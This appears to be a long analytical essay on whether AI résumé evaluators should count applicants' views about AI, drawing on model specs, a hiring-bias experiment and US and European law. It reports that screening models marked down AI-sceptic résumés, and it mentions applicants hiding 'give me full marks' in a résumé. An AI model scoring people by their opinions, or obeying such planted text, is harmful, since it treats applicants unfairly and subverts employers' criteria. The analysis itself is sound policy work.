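Even if a view did predict performance, a direct test would take away most of its value as a predictor. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of enthusiasts and 60% of sceptics have the skill of catching payroll errors. An employer who knew nothing else would have some reason to prefer an enthusiast. Now suppose the employer gives everyone a test that 90% of people with the skill pass and 90% of people without it fail.

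Of 100 enthusiasts, 63 have the skill and pass, and 3 pass by luck. Of 100 sceptics, 54 have the skill and pass, and 4 pass by luck. Then

*P*(skill | pass, enthusiast) = 63/66 ≈ 95%

*P*(skill | pass, sceptic) = 54/58 ≈ 93%.

The gap has fallen from 10 percentage points to about 2. An employer who picks at random from all 124 people who passed will get someone with the skill 94.4% of the time. Picking only from the enthusiasts raises this to 95.5%, but excludes 54 skilled sceptics. A second independent test of the same quality would cut the gap among those who pass both to about 0.3 points.

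The result depends on having a good test. If the test were right only 60% of the time, the gap among those who pass would still be 8 to 9 points, and the view would keep most of its value as evidence. Some qualities are also hard to test in an afternoon. An applicant who suspects that a batch contains planted errors will look for them, but may stop looking eight months into a job where the software has always been right. The findings of Lee and colleagues concern this kind of everyday vigilance, and the case for counting a view about AI is strongest here. An employer could plant a few errors during the probation period instead of relying on the view, but that would be too late to help decide whom to hire.

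### How far "relevant" can stretch

The main objection to this position is that almost any preference can be called relevant. Depending on which candidates they prefer, employers can say that doubts about AI show a lack of adaptability or that enthusiasm shows a lack of critical thinking, and that every job requires the missing quality. AI evaluators can supply such reasons too. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues, screening models often justified rejecting the sceptical version of a résumé by calling the other version more "efficient" or "strategic", although both described the same person with the same record.

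Supporters reply that the employer must write down what is relevant before anyone, human or AI, reads an application. For each exception, the employer would name the task, the view that bears on it, the direction in which it counts and why a direct test won't be enough. For the payroll job, the hospital might write that the manager has to find errors in the AI's monthly pay run, that a planted-error test will measure this, and that views about AI therefore don't count. The politician might write that the adviser will have to argue in public for a halt to frontier AI. The evaluator would apply the list and could not add to it.

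Many employers have not told their staff which AI skills their jobs require. The employment platform Oyster surveyed more than 1,000 HR leaders in August 2026, and Dobson reported the results in *‘It basically underlies everything we do in HR’* (2026). Two-thirds had added AI skills to the requirements of traditionally non-technical jobs, but 46% of those had never formally told their staff. Frederick Morgeson, a management professor at Michigan State University, rejected the excuse that jobs now change too fast to describe, because even jobs that technology is transforming stay somewhat stable from month to month. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School pointed out that when companies update job descriptions, they tend to add requirements without removing any. Screening software that matches applications against a long list can then exclude the people with the most relevant skills. An employer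 that writes down its AI requirements should therefore also delete old ones.

A written criterion can still be a bad one. Publishing Zapier's 2025 rubric, for example, did not show that scepticism makes people worse at their jobs. But writing criteria down in advance stops an employer from inventing a reason to fit a particular applicant, and it gives people something to challenge, in addition to whatever tests the law applies to job requirements. Duolingo, the language-learning company, announced in April 2025 that it would consider AI use in performance reviews. Some employees then asked whether the company wanted them to use AI for its own sake, according to Munis. A year later, its chief executive said it had dropped the criterion and that what mattered most was doing the job as well as possible.

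## The case for leaving the decision to the employer or to a human judge

Duolingo was free to adopt or drop its rule on AI use. Some people think employers should have the same freedom over views about AI, and that an AI evaluator should apply whatever criteria the employer chooses. Others think the AI should leave the decision to a person when an applicant's view concerns AI. Both proposals are about who decides, and under either one sceptics could be favoured, penalised or ignored.

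### The employer's choice

Under the relevance test, the hospital needs a reason that a payroll expert would accept. Supporters of employer choice would let it prefer applicant A to applicant B because its board wants staff who share its enthusiasm for AI. The hospital would have to stay within the law, but it would not have to show that enthusiasts run payroll better.

One argument for leaving the decision to the employer is freedom of association. People who set up an organisation to pursue a cause can normally choose colleagues who share it. If a charity that campaigns against AI-generated illustration had to hire without regard to views about AI, people who like the technology could eventually make up most of its staff, and the campaign might gradually end. A group campaigning for faster AI development faces the same risk from hiring people who oppose it. A model maker whose evaluator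 refused to consider these views would be overruling both groups on the issue they were set up to campaign about.

The argument is strongest for people who speak for the cause or set its direction. It is weaker for the charity's payroll manager, although in a tiny organisation the payroll manager may also write the newsletter, and weaker still for the hospital, which exists to treat patients. It also weakens with scale, because AI enthusiasts turned away by a charity with 12 staff can work almost anywhere else, while sceptics turned away by most large employers have few other options.

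Accountability is a better argument for ordinary employers. When the hospital rejects B because of an opinion, B can complain to the hospital, a journalist can question the board, and the board can change the policy. Nobody can hold the model accountable like this, and its maker probably doesn't know about the vacancy. So the institution that has to answer for the result should set the criteria. If an evaluator dropped a criterion without telling the hospital, the hospital would have to defend a ranking it had not chosen. But this reasoning assumes that someone at the hospital made the decision, which isn't the case when a manager explains it by saying "the software ranked them that way."

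Leaving the decision to employers also spreads control among thousands of organizations, which would at least make different mistakes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against concentrating the benefits or control of AI among a few. If model makers decided whether views about AI count, a handful of companies with a commercial interest in the answer would be deciding for nearly everyone.

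### When the employer says nothing

Many employers have probably never thought about the question. Many of the companies in Oyster's survey hadn't even told their staff about new AI requirements, so probably few have written instructions about opinions on AI. Suppose 100 employers use the same model. Ten tell it to prefer enthusiasts, ten tell it to ignore views about AI, and 80 say nothing. The model's default then applies to the 80. If it leans against sceptics, as all seven models did in the experiments by Mao and colleagues, those employers will penalise sceptics without having chosen to.

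Vague criteria similarly leave the important choice to the model. If an employer asks for someone "adaptable" or "forward-looking", the model has to decide whether B's insistence on human decisions counts against B.

One obvious fix is for the evaluator to ignore views about AI unless the employer tells it otherwise. The charity could still ask it to count them, and the hospital would get neutrality by default. Employer choice would then become viewpoint neutrality with exceptions on request. Most supporters of employer choice could probably accept that, since employers would keep all their options and somebody would be more likely to make the decision.

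### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and no customer can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers (customers who build software on the models) and then instructions from users. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, so a hospital that built its own evaluator could generally tell it how to treat views about AI.

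A hospital that bought its evaluator might have less control. The vendor could be the developer and the hospital's recruiter only a user, in which case the vendor's instructions would prevail in a conflict. Leaving the decision to the employer would then mean leaving it to the vendor. Applicants have the least authority, because a model should by default treat instructions in an attached file as information, not as commands. This sensibly stops applicants from slipping "give me full marks" into a résumé, but it also means that B cannot tell the evaluator to disregard an opinion.

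OpenAI defends developers' latitude partly by saying it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on end users to do worse in an open market. Competition is less reassuring in hiring, because the employer is the paying customer and a rejected applicant who is sceptical of AI will rarely find out which rule was responsible.

Under OpenAI's root-level fairness rule, models should uphold fairness by "considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details". They should apply the same standards to similar cases and show no preference based on demographic details or protected traits unless law or context requires it. In OpenAI's example, a model scores the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem twice, once under the name Mike and once under the name Maria, and should give both a 5.

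The document has no such example for opinions and does not address judging people by their views about AI. An employer could argue that the criterion it stated makes such a view relevant. An applicant could reply that a payroll manager's opinion of chatbots is irrelevant whatever the employer says. If the applicant is right, no employer can override the rule, because it is at the root level.

Two of OpenAI's other examples support the employer's reading, though only by analogy. The model should leave out the exclusion when asked for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, but include it when asked for one that excludes parents. It would therefore probably also write a job advertisement that excludes AI sceptics. However, writing an advertisement is different from scoring the people who answer it, and OpenAI separately promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted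 or scaled exclusion". It doesn't define the phrase, which might cover hundreds of employers using one model to screen out sceptics, although OpenAI may well have had more serious uses in mind.

OpenAI is more direct about its own interests. A model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI or other language model providers, and it should write a critique of OpenAI if a user asks for one. An evaluator that marked down a critic to protect sales would clearly break these rules. But the rules cover only what a model aims at and what it will write. If a model had no forbidden aim but had learned to associate doubts about AI with weak candidates, the critic would still lose the interview.

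OpenAI's default isn't neutral about technology either. Under one of its style rules, models should be "rationally optimistic" and take inspiration from the way technology has created opportunities. This default concerns how a model talks to people, so it may not affect scores, and users and developers can change it. Still, an employer who gives no instructions about AI is relying on a model whose maker wants it to be hopeful about technology.

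Another default makes the employer's silence harder to notice. When software will read the output, the model should return exactly what the request asks for, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. An evaluator told to rate "adaptability" from 1 to 5 should therefore give a number rather than ask the hospital whether B's caution counts.

OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern teenagers, unsupported premises and clarity about what a model can do. The list doesn't mention fairness or developers' authority. According to the 2025 text, OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow it, so even a clear rule would be weak evidence of how an evaluator behaves.

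### What Anthropic tells its models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its general-access Claude models, relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. Anthropic asks Claude to treat a business that deploys it rather like a fairly trusted employer. Claude should normally follow the business's instructions without being given reasons, as long as there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Claude could therefore probably follow an instruction to prefer AI enthusiasts, but should not follow one to discriminate illegally.

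Anthropic also asks Claude to be even-handed on contested questions, as people expect a judge or a civil servant to be. This request mostly concerns how Claude discusses a subject, and a model can describe both sides of a debate fairly while still giving one side's supporters lower marks.

Claude may weigh legal, financial or reputational harm that its behaviour could cause Anthropic, but should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight. An applicant's criticism of Anthropic should therefore not count against the applicant. This may be difficult to apply, and *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* includes the question of how a model should take Anthropic's interests into account. None of these provisions mentions judging people by their views about AI. Anthropic also has models for specialised uses that don't fully fit the constitution, so an employer can't assume that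 every evaluator built on Anthropic's technology follows it.

An employer who states a lawful criterion can therefore expect either company's models to apply it in most cases. If the employer states none, the model has to interpret a general request for fairness on its own.

### An evaluator that steps aside

Judges with a stake in a case recuse themselves, and another judge hears it. An AI evaluator could do something similar by passing an application to a person whenever the applicant's view concerns AI. The advantage is that nobody would have to prove the model is biased, because suspicion that it has a stake in the decision would be enough.

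An evaluator may recognise a conflict too late. A judge can often spot one from the names of the parties, before hearing any evidence, but an evaluator finds out what B thinks by reading B's letter. By then the opinion may have affected its assessment of the rest of the application, and the recruiter may also see any score it has already produced. To avoid this, the hospital would need a separate program to look for views about AI before scoring starts. That program would miss some views, and might overlook applicant D's if D's résumé lists a job at a campaign group but states no opinion.

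The hospital also has to decide when a person should take over from the AI. If this happens only when an applicant criticises AI, a person judges the sceptics while the AI judges the enthusiasts, and the hospital has to compare marks given by different standards. Handing over applications that praise AI as well helps, but applicants who never mention AI would still have a different judge from everyone else. The fairest approach is for a person to assess every applicant for a job as soon as one of them expresses a view about AI. With 300 applicants at four minutes each, a single sentence would then require 20 hours of reading. Because so many vacancies now list AI skills, most pools of that size would contain such a sentence. Recusal on these terms would come close to giving up AI evaluators, which many of the people who told YouGov they opposed AI filtering might welcome.

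Letting applicants ask for a human judge avoids the problem of detection. Zapier, for example, lets candidates decline its AI interview without penalty. But the request may itself suggest that the applicant distrusts AI, so ideally the human judge would not know who made it.

Human judges have views about AI too. A court can usually find a judge with no connection to the parties, but nearly everyone who works in recruitment in 2026 has an opinion about AI. Using two reviewers who disagree about AI would give some protection against bias but would cost twice as much. Recruiters' biases at least differ, whereas employers that share a model all get the same bias.

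### Whether human review corrects the AI

When employers promise that a person makes the final decision, they often mean that the AI makes recommendations and a person checks them, which is weaker than recusal. In the University of Washington experiment with 528 people, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) tested how well this works when the recommendations are racially biased. They gave each participant four hiring tasks, with four minutes per task to read five résumés and choose three people to interview.

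Two of the candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. Anyone who picked three of them had to favour one racial group by two to one. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose that person, since the choice suggested inattention. After this and another exclusion, 1,526 decisions remained.

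Participants did the first task without AI recommendations. The other three tasks came with simulated recommendations, which were balanced in one task, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked similar résumés, and also tested the reverse, with the AI favouring the other group. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Participants heard only that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and made decisions more efficient.

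The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner. The last column is the estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates.

| AI recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Balanced | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
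| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

When the AI always favoured white candidates, complete obedience would have meant 100%, so human review removed about a fifth of the severe bias:

(100 − 90.4) / (100 − 49.3) ≈ 0.19.

The fraction was almost the same when the AI always favoured non-white candidates. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, review removed between a quarter and a third of the severe bias. For high-status jobs, it removed essentially none of the moderate bias, which is the kind the researchers had modelled on real systems.

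Distrust of the recommendations gave participants limited protection against bias. Among those who called the recommendations poor quality, severe bias towards non-white candidates for high-status jobs still cut the chance of favouring white candidates by about 45 percentage points. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias that matched the familiar stereotype (white candidates for high-status jobs, non-white candidates for low-status ones) shifted choices by only 4 points on average, but severe bias in the opposite direction shifted them by 49. These comparisons were exploratory, but they are discouraging for applicants who are sceptical of AI. Most people have heard of racial discrimination in hiring, but far fewer would think to look for discrimination against people who distrust chatbots.

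The experiment may overstate how readily recruiters follow AI recommendations. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could reasonably use the AI to break a tie without choosing someone worse. A recruiter might overrule the AI more often if it passed over someone obviously better. Most participants were not professional recruiters, although Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience made a difference. Each participant also saw at most one severely biased set of recommendations, and nobody can reliably detect a pattern in a single shortlist. Real recruiters see many shortlists, but they rarely see two applications that differ only in the candidate's views about AI, so a sceptic's low score will usually look like any other low score.

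Taking a bias test before choosing candidates may help people choose more fairly. Half of the participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers often use such tests in bias training. The choices of those who took it first tended to be about 13% less stereotypical, though no individual comparison was statistically significant. Warning recruiters about a bias against AI sceptics might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test that.

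The results support recusal more than review. Participants who saw no recommendations treated the racial groups about equally, so withholding the AI's recommendations from the others would have prevented nearly all of the bias. People might be less even-handed about views on AI, because fewer of them recognise a norm against taking sides there. If the hospital wants a person's judgement to count, the recruiter should assess the four applicants before seeing the evaluator's scores, and then look into any disagreement. That takes longer than approving a ranked list, and a hospital that bought the software to save time will be tempted to skip it.

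## What law says about judging people by their opinions

Employers, vendors and model makers must stay within the law when they choose the criteria for judging people. In the United States, a government hospital can rarely reject a payroll manager for an opinion, but a private hospital in most states can. European law protects opinions more widely in principle, though data-protection law may help applicants more in practice than employment law does. None of the laws discussed below mentions views about AI, so an applicant usually has to show that the view is political. Religious and philosophical objections to AI have separate protection.

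### Public employers in the United States

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution limits the government's power to penalise people for what they say or believe. Under its rule of viewpoint neutrality, officials can sometimes favour one subject over another, but they can't normally favour one side of a subject. In *Rosenberger v. Rector and Visitors of University of Virginia* (Kennedy, 1995), the Supreme Court ruled by five to four that the university had discriminated by viewpoint when it paid outside printers for a variety of student publications but refused to pay for a Christian student newspaper. By the same reasoning, a state university that funds student magazines about technology could turn down a poetry magazine, but it could not fund a magazine that praises AI and refuse one that attacks it.

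The rule doesn't apply when the government speaks for itself. A state agency that wants schools to use more AI can hire writers to promote the idea, and it doesn't have to pay for leaflets criticizing it.

Employment cases are harder to decide because a government employer needs some control over what its staff say. An Illinois school board dismissed a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for criticising it in a letter to a newspaper. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court weighed his interest in commenting on public matters as a citizen against the state's interest in efficient public services, and ruled for him. Later decisions limited this protection to speech on matters of public concern and excluded statements employees make as part of their duties.

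Applicant D's campaign for a halt to frontier AI is clearly about a matter of public concern. Applicant B's remark that a person should answer for the payroll figures is less clear-cut. A court could read it as a contribution to public debate, or as a description of how B likes to work, which would get little protection.

### Allegiance as a job requirement

The Supreme Court's cases on patronage, the practice of giving government jobs to political supporters, come closest to the relevance test. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a new Democratic sheriff in Cook County, Illinois, dismissed Republican staff. In *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), a Democratic public defender in New York State tried to replace two Republican assistants. The Court ruled against both officials, but it allowed governments to require party allegiance where the job calls for it.

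The third case extended the rule to hiring. Governor James Thompson of Illinois froze state hiring in 1980 and required agencies to get his office's permission to fill a post. The plaintiffs said they had lost out because they didn't support the Republican Party. According to Illinois Periodicals Online, they were a rehabilitation counsellor, an equipment operator, a garage worker, a dietary manager and an applicant for a prison guard job. In *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials could not base promotions, transfers, recalls or hiring for such low-level jobs on party support.

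Under *Branti*, the exception applies only if the government proves that party allegiance is an appropriate requirement for doing the job effectively. Seniority alone doesn't decide this. The Court gave three examples. A governor can insist that speechwriters share the governor's politics, because they could hardly do the job otherwise. A state university's football coach makes policy of a kind, but party has no bearing on coaching. If state law requires two election judges from different parties at each polling place, party matters even though the judges make no policy.

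The exception covers only requirements of the job, which is a stricter test than whether an expert would like to know the person's views. Even if AI enthusiasts made slightly better payroll managers on average, enthusiasm would not be a requirement of the job, so a hospital hiring a payroll manager would not qualify for the exception. A politician who wants an adviser to argue for a halt to frontier AI probably would.

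The patronage cases concern party support, but D may belong to a campaign group with no link to a party. In that case, a court would probably use the *Pickering* balance, which gives the employer more room to argue. D might therefore have a stronger claim as a member of a small party that opposes frontier AI than as a campaigner for the same policy. This would be an odd result, because the difference has no bearing on how well D does payroll work.

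A public employer also has a defence that resembles the swap test. Under *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), if someone shows that protected speech was a substantial reason for a decision, the employer can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. Suppose the hospital interviews everyone who scores at least 75, and D scores 71. If D's application averages 73 over repeated runs with the campaigning removed, the hospital has evidence that the campaigning made no difference to the outcome, but if it averages 78, D has good evidence that it did. Courts have rarely had such direct evidence, because a human recruiter can't forget an application and read it again.

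### Grants that ChatGPT flagged

The most relevant recent ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), is about research grants. In April 2025, the U.S. government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body President Trump had created, used ChatGPT to choose many of them. According to the ruling, a DOGE employee, Justin Fox, entered each grant's description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The answer had to begin with "yes" or "no" and give a reason, all in under 120 characters.

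The government cancelled 1,057 grants on this basis. ChatGPT had answered "yes" for an anthology of fiction by Soviet Jewish writers about the Holocaust, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a museum of metalwork, and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. McMahon, a federal judge in New York, called the cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". ChatGPT's errors didn't affect that conclusion, because the officials had set out to remove grants that they thought expressed a disfavoured view.

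The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, chosen the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had decided to keep after reading ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it. On May 7, 2026, McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, and the endowment has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

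A court would therefore probably not excuse a public hospital that told its evaluator to find applicants who are "negative about AI" and then blamed the software. The ruling helps a sceptic less if the hospital asks only for "adaptable" people and the model marks sceptics down unprompted. First Amendment claims usually depend on the employer's reason for a decision, and here nobody at the hospital would have acted because of the applicant's views. The sceptic could argue that the hospital adopted the model's bias by accepting its scores unchecked, especially if someone had warned the hospital about it. McMahon's criticism of DOGE for adopting ChatGPT's answers wholesale supports that argument somewhat, but DOGE had also chosen the criterion deliberately.

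A model may also attribute a view to someone who doesn't hold it. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), which McMahon cites, a city demoted a police officer after colleagues saw him holding a campaign sign. He was collecting it for his mother and wasn't involved in the campaign. The Supreme Court let him sue because the city had demoted him for what it believed was political activity. If a public hospital rejected an applicant as an anti-AI activist because of posts by someone with the same name, the applicant could probably sue on the same basis.

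### The loyalty question

A second case involved job applicants, though not AI. From 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the U.S. civil service, had agencies give applicants for non-political jobs an essay question. It asked how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities" if hired, and which one or two orders or initiatives mattered to them. Early postings with the question included jobs for a meat cutter and a laundry worker, according to Axios' *White House sued over its "loyalist" hiring policy* (2025). By September 2026, the question had appeared in more than 70,000 postings, according to the unions' lawyers.

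Three unions sued. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring* reports that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, replied that the essays were optional and that hiring decisions could not take political or ideological beliefs into account. On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole in Boston blocked the question while the case continues. O'Toole thought applicants could reasonably see it as an attempt to find out their politics, according to Raymond (2026), *US judge blocks Trump administration’s ‘loyalty’ question for job applicants*. He found that the unions were likely to show that the government has no legitimate interest in asking civil service applicants about their political beliefs. However, Wagner (2026), in *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*, reports that O'Toole found he could not stop agencies from considering the answers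 they already had.

The decision is preliminary, but it suggests that public employers should be careful about what an AI interviewer asks. "How would you check this tool's output?" is a question about the job, but "Which of our AI initiatives matters most to you, and how would you advance it?" closely resembles OPM's question, at least where the initiative is politically disputed. Promising not to score the answer may not be enough, since applicants can't know whether the employer will keep the promise.

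### Screening of foreign nationals

In September 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian advocacy. The judge set the policy aside in January 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers brought the case. The government's appeal was still before the First Circuit, a regional appeals court, in August.

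In July 2026, Judge James Boasberg in Washington blocked a policy that exposed foreign researchers of disinformation and hate speech to visa denials and deportation. Raymond (2026) reported in *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers* that Boasberg found the policy probably violated the First Amendment by treating research and advocacy in favour of content moderation as grounds for exclusion. The policy combined a view with a line of work, much as an evaluator might combine D's opinions with a past job at a campaign group.

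A third case concerns the government's alleged use of AI and other automated tools to monitor what noncitizens lawfully in the country say online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group which supports the three unions that sued, describes the monitoring in *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025). On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the suit, which means only that it can proceed. If the unions win, the court's reasoning could matter to public employers whose background-check tools search for "controversial" posts.

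### Private employers in the United States

The First Amendment restricts governments, so it does not stop a private hospital from rejecting someone for an opinion. Public funding alone doesn't change this. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court treated a private school's decisions to dismiss staff as private even though the school got nearly all its income from public sources. Federal employment-discrimination law covers traits such as race, sex and religion but not political opinion.

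Some states and cities have filled part of the gap, and their laws differ in what they count as political.

| Place | What a private employer may not penalise | D's campaign for a halt | B's opinion in a cover letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Political activity, which includes promoting a cause | Probably protected | Probably not protected |
| New York | Running for office, campaigning for a candidate, or raising funds for a candidate, party or political advocacy group, in each case outside work | Protected only if D does one of these things | Not protected |
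| District of Columbia | Belonging to or endorsing a political party | Protected only as support for a party | Not protected |
| Seattle | Beliefs about the purpose or conduct of government, and related conduct that doesn't interfere with the job | Probably protected | Probably not protected |

California's protection is broad because its Supreme Court held in *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979) that campaigning for gay rights was political activity and that the law was not limited to party politics. The court described political activity as supporting a candidate or cause and taking some action to promote it. D does both, while B has an opinion about payroll software but isn't trying to get anyone else to adopt it. One of California's two main provisions forbids a "rule, regulation, or policy" that controls employees' politics. An instruction to mark down campaigners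 would fit those words well, but a bias that the employer doesn't know about might not.

New York's law is more precise, with strange results for D. Collecting donations for a group that lobbies for a halt would count as political activity, but marching with it would not. The law also makes an exception for activity that creates a material conflict of interest related to the employer's business interests. A frontier model developer could try to use this exception against D, but a hospital would struggle to.

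District of Columbia law bans hiring discrimination based on political affiliation, but it defines affiliation by party. No major American party is identified with one position on AI, so the law would protect few views about AI. An employer might still break the law if its evaluator treated an applicant's opposition to AI as a sign of support for a particular party and marked the applicant down for that support.

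Seattle's definition is the most useful to someone with an unusual opinion, because the belief need not belong to any party or group. If B had written that the government should require human approval of every payment, that would probably count, because it is about what government should do. The belief that payroll managers should check their figures probably would not count, because it is about payroll rather than government.

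The National Labor Relations Act, a federal law, protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not their objection is political. An employer generally can't punish clerks for jointly objecting to AI monitoring. It also can't refuse to hire people because they belong to a union. But the Act excludes supervisors, and the courts have excluded managers who set policy, so the hospital's payroll manager may well not be covered.

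### Political opinion in international and European law

Many countries have promised to protect people from discrimination at work based on political opinion. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted Convention 111 in 1958. It counts as discrimination any distinction based on political opinion that impairs equal opportunity in employment, including access to jobs and treatment in them. It makes an exception for the "inherent requirements" of a particular job, which is close to the American rule on patronage. The convention binds the states that ratify it, not employers directly, and the United States has never ratified it.

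Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights uses wider language, prohibiting discrimination based on "political or any other opinion". B's view would qualify even if no court thought it political. But the Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states only when they implement EU law. The main EU directive on equal treatment in employment covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not political opinion. An applicant to a private hospital therefore usually has to rely on national law, which varies.

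British law could leave a worker who was dismissed over his politics without a remedy. Arthur Redfearn drove a bus in Bradford for the company Serco, mostly carrying disabled passengers of Asian origin. Nobody had complained about his work, and his supervisor, who was of Asian origin, had nominated him for an award. In 2004 he won a council seat for the far-right British National Party, and Serco dismissed him. He had worked there less than a year, too short a time to claim unfair dismissal, and the courts rejected his claim of race discrimination.

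In *Redfearn v. United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by four to three that Britain had violated Redfearn's freedom of association. The majority said that British law should have given him a way to have a court weigh his political affiliation against the concerns of his employer, Serco, but it did not say that Serco had to keep him. Parliament responded in 2013 by removing the minimum period of service for unfair dismissal claims by people who say their employer dismissed them for their political opinions or affiliation.

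That change protects employees but not applicants. If a private hospital in England refuses to interview D because of the campaign, D can't claim unfair dismissal, because D never had the job. D would instead have to show that the view is a protected belief. In Northern Ireland, fair-employment law, written after decades of sectarian discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate by political opinion when they hire.

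### Data about opinions

European data-protection law can help at an earlier stage because it restricts what an evaluator does with information about opinions. Under Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may not process personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies. Scoring a cover letter counts as processing. The GDPR doesn't define a political opinion, but support for a campaign to change government policy on AI is hard to describe as anything else. B's habit of checking figures reveals much less about B's political or philosophical views.

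The rule protects information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly just as it protects a direct statement of that fact. The EU's Court of Justice held this in a 2022 case about a Lithuanian law that required some people in public life to publish declarations of their interests online. A declaration that named a partner could reveal the person's sexual orientation. In the same way, a job at a campaign group on D's résumé could count as data revealing a political opinion, even if D never states one.

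One exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, which may include D's speeches and open posts. Another is explicit consent, but regulators doubt that job applicants can consent freely, since they may fear being rejected if they refuse. Even where an exception applies, the employer needs a lawful purpose and may use only the data necessary for it, so a hospital would have trouble explaining why it needs D's speeches to choose a payroll manager.

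The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions can use sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Employers often reply that the restriction doesn't apply to them because a person makes the final choice. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI's ranking of applicants if the recruiter nearly always interviews those at the top. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that many recruiters may do this.

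### What bias audits leave out

Laws that require employers to check their hiring tools for bias mostly concern other traits. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools within the year before their use. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two:

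impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most-selected category.

The audit's categories do not include opinions. Suppose a tool selects 40% of enthusiasts and 24% of equally qualified sceptics. The impact ratio for sceptics would be 0.6, well below the four-fifths that American regulators use as a rough sign of possible discrimination. If sceptics were equally common among men and women and in every ethnic group, this difference would not show up in the audit. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

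The EU's AI Act is more open-ended because it doesn't list specific traits. It classes hiring tools as high-risk and requires their developers to examine training and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes "any other opinion" among the grounds of discrimination, so a regulator could reasonably expect developers to look for bias against AI sceptics. A developer could answer that no EU employment directive covers opinions of this kind, and the Act doesn't settle the point. Public bodies that use high-risk systems must also assess the risks to the fundamental rights of the people affected, so a public hospital in Europe would have a second occasion to consider how its system treats people's opinions.

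These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools. The Act's outright bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, to infer that person's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. This ban doesn't stop an AI interviewer from inferring D's politics from D's cover letter.

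To audit for opinions in the New York way, an employer would have to find out which applicants are sceptics so that it could calculate their selection rate, and the GDPR restricts collecting that information. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect bias, but only under strict conditions. Testing with counterfactual pairs of invented applicants avoids this problem because it doesn't require collecting real applicants' opinions.

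### Applicant D at two hospitals

Suppose D applies to be payroll manager at an American county hospital. D does the work as well as anyone and uses AI for it, so the hospital can't say that D would refuse part of the job. Payroll managers don't speak for the county on technology, so the exception for posts that require allegiance doesn't apply. The hospital would have to rely on the *Pickering* balance and show that D's campaigning threatens its services. General embarrassment would probably not be enough. The hospital would have a better case if D had publicly urged patients to boycott its own AI system. An equally prominent campaigner for faster AI development would have the same protection as D.

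Suppose a private hospital uses the same evaluator. In most US states, it can set the evaluator to reject anyone who campaigns against frontier AI, and D would have no claim based on political opinion. In California, D could probably sue under state law. In New York, the result might depend on whether D had collected donations or only carried a banner. A private hospital in France or Germany would have to justify processing D's political opinions at all.

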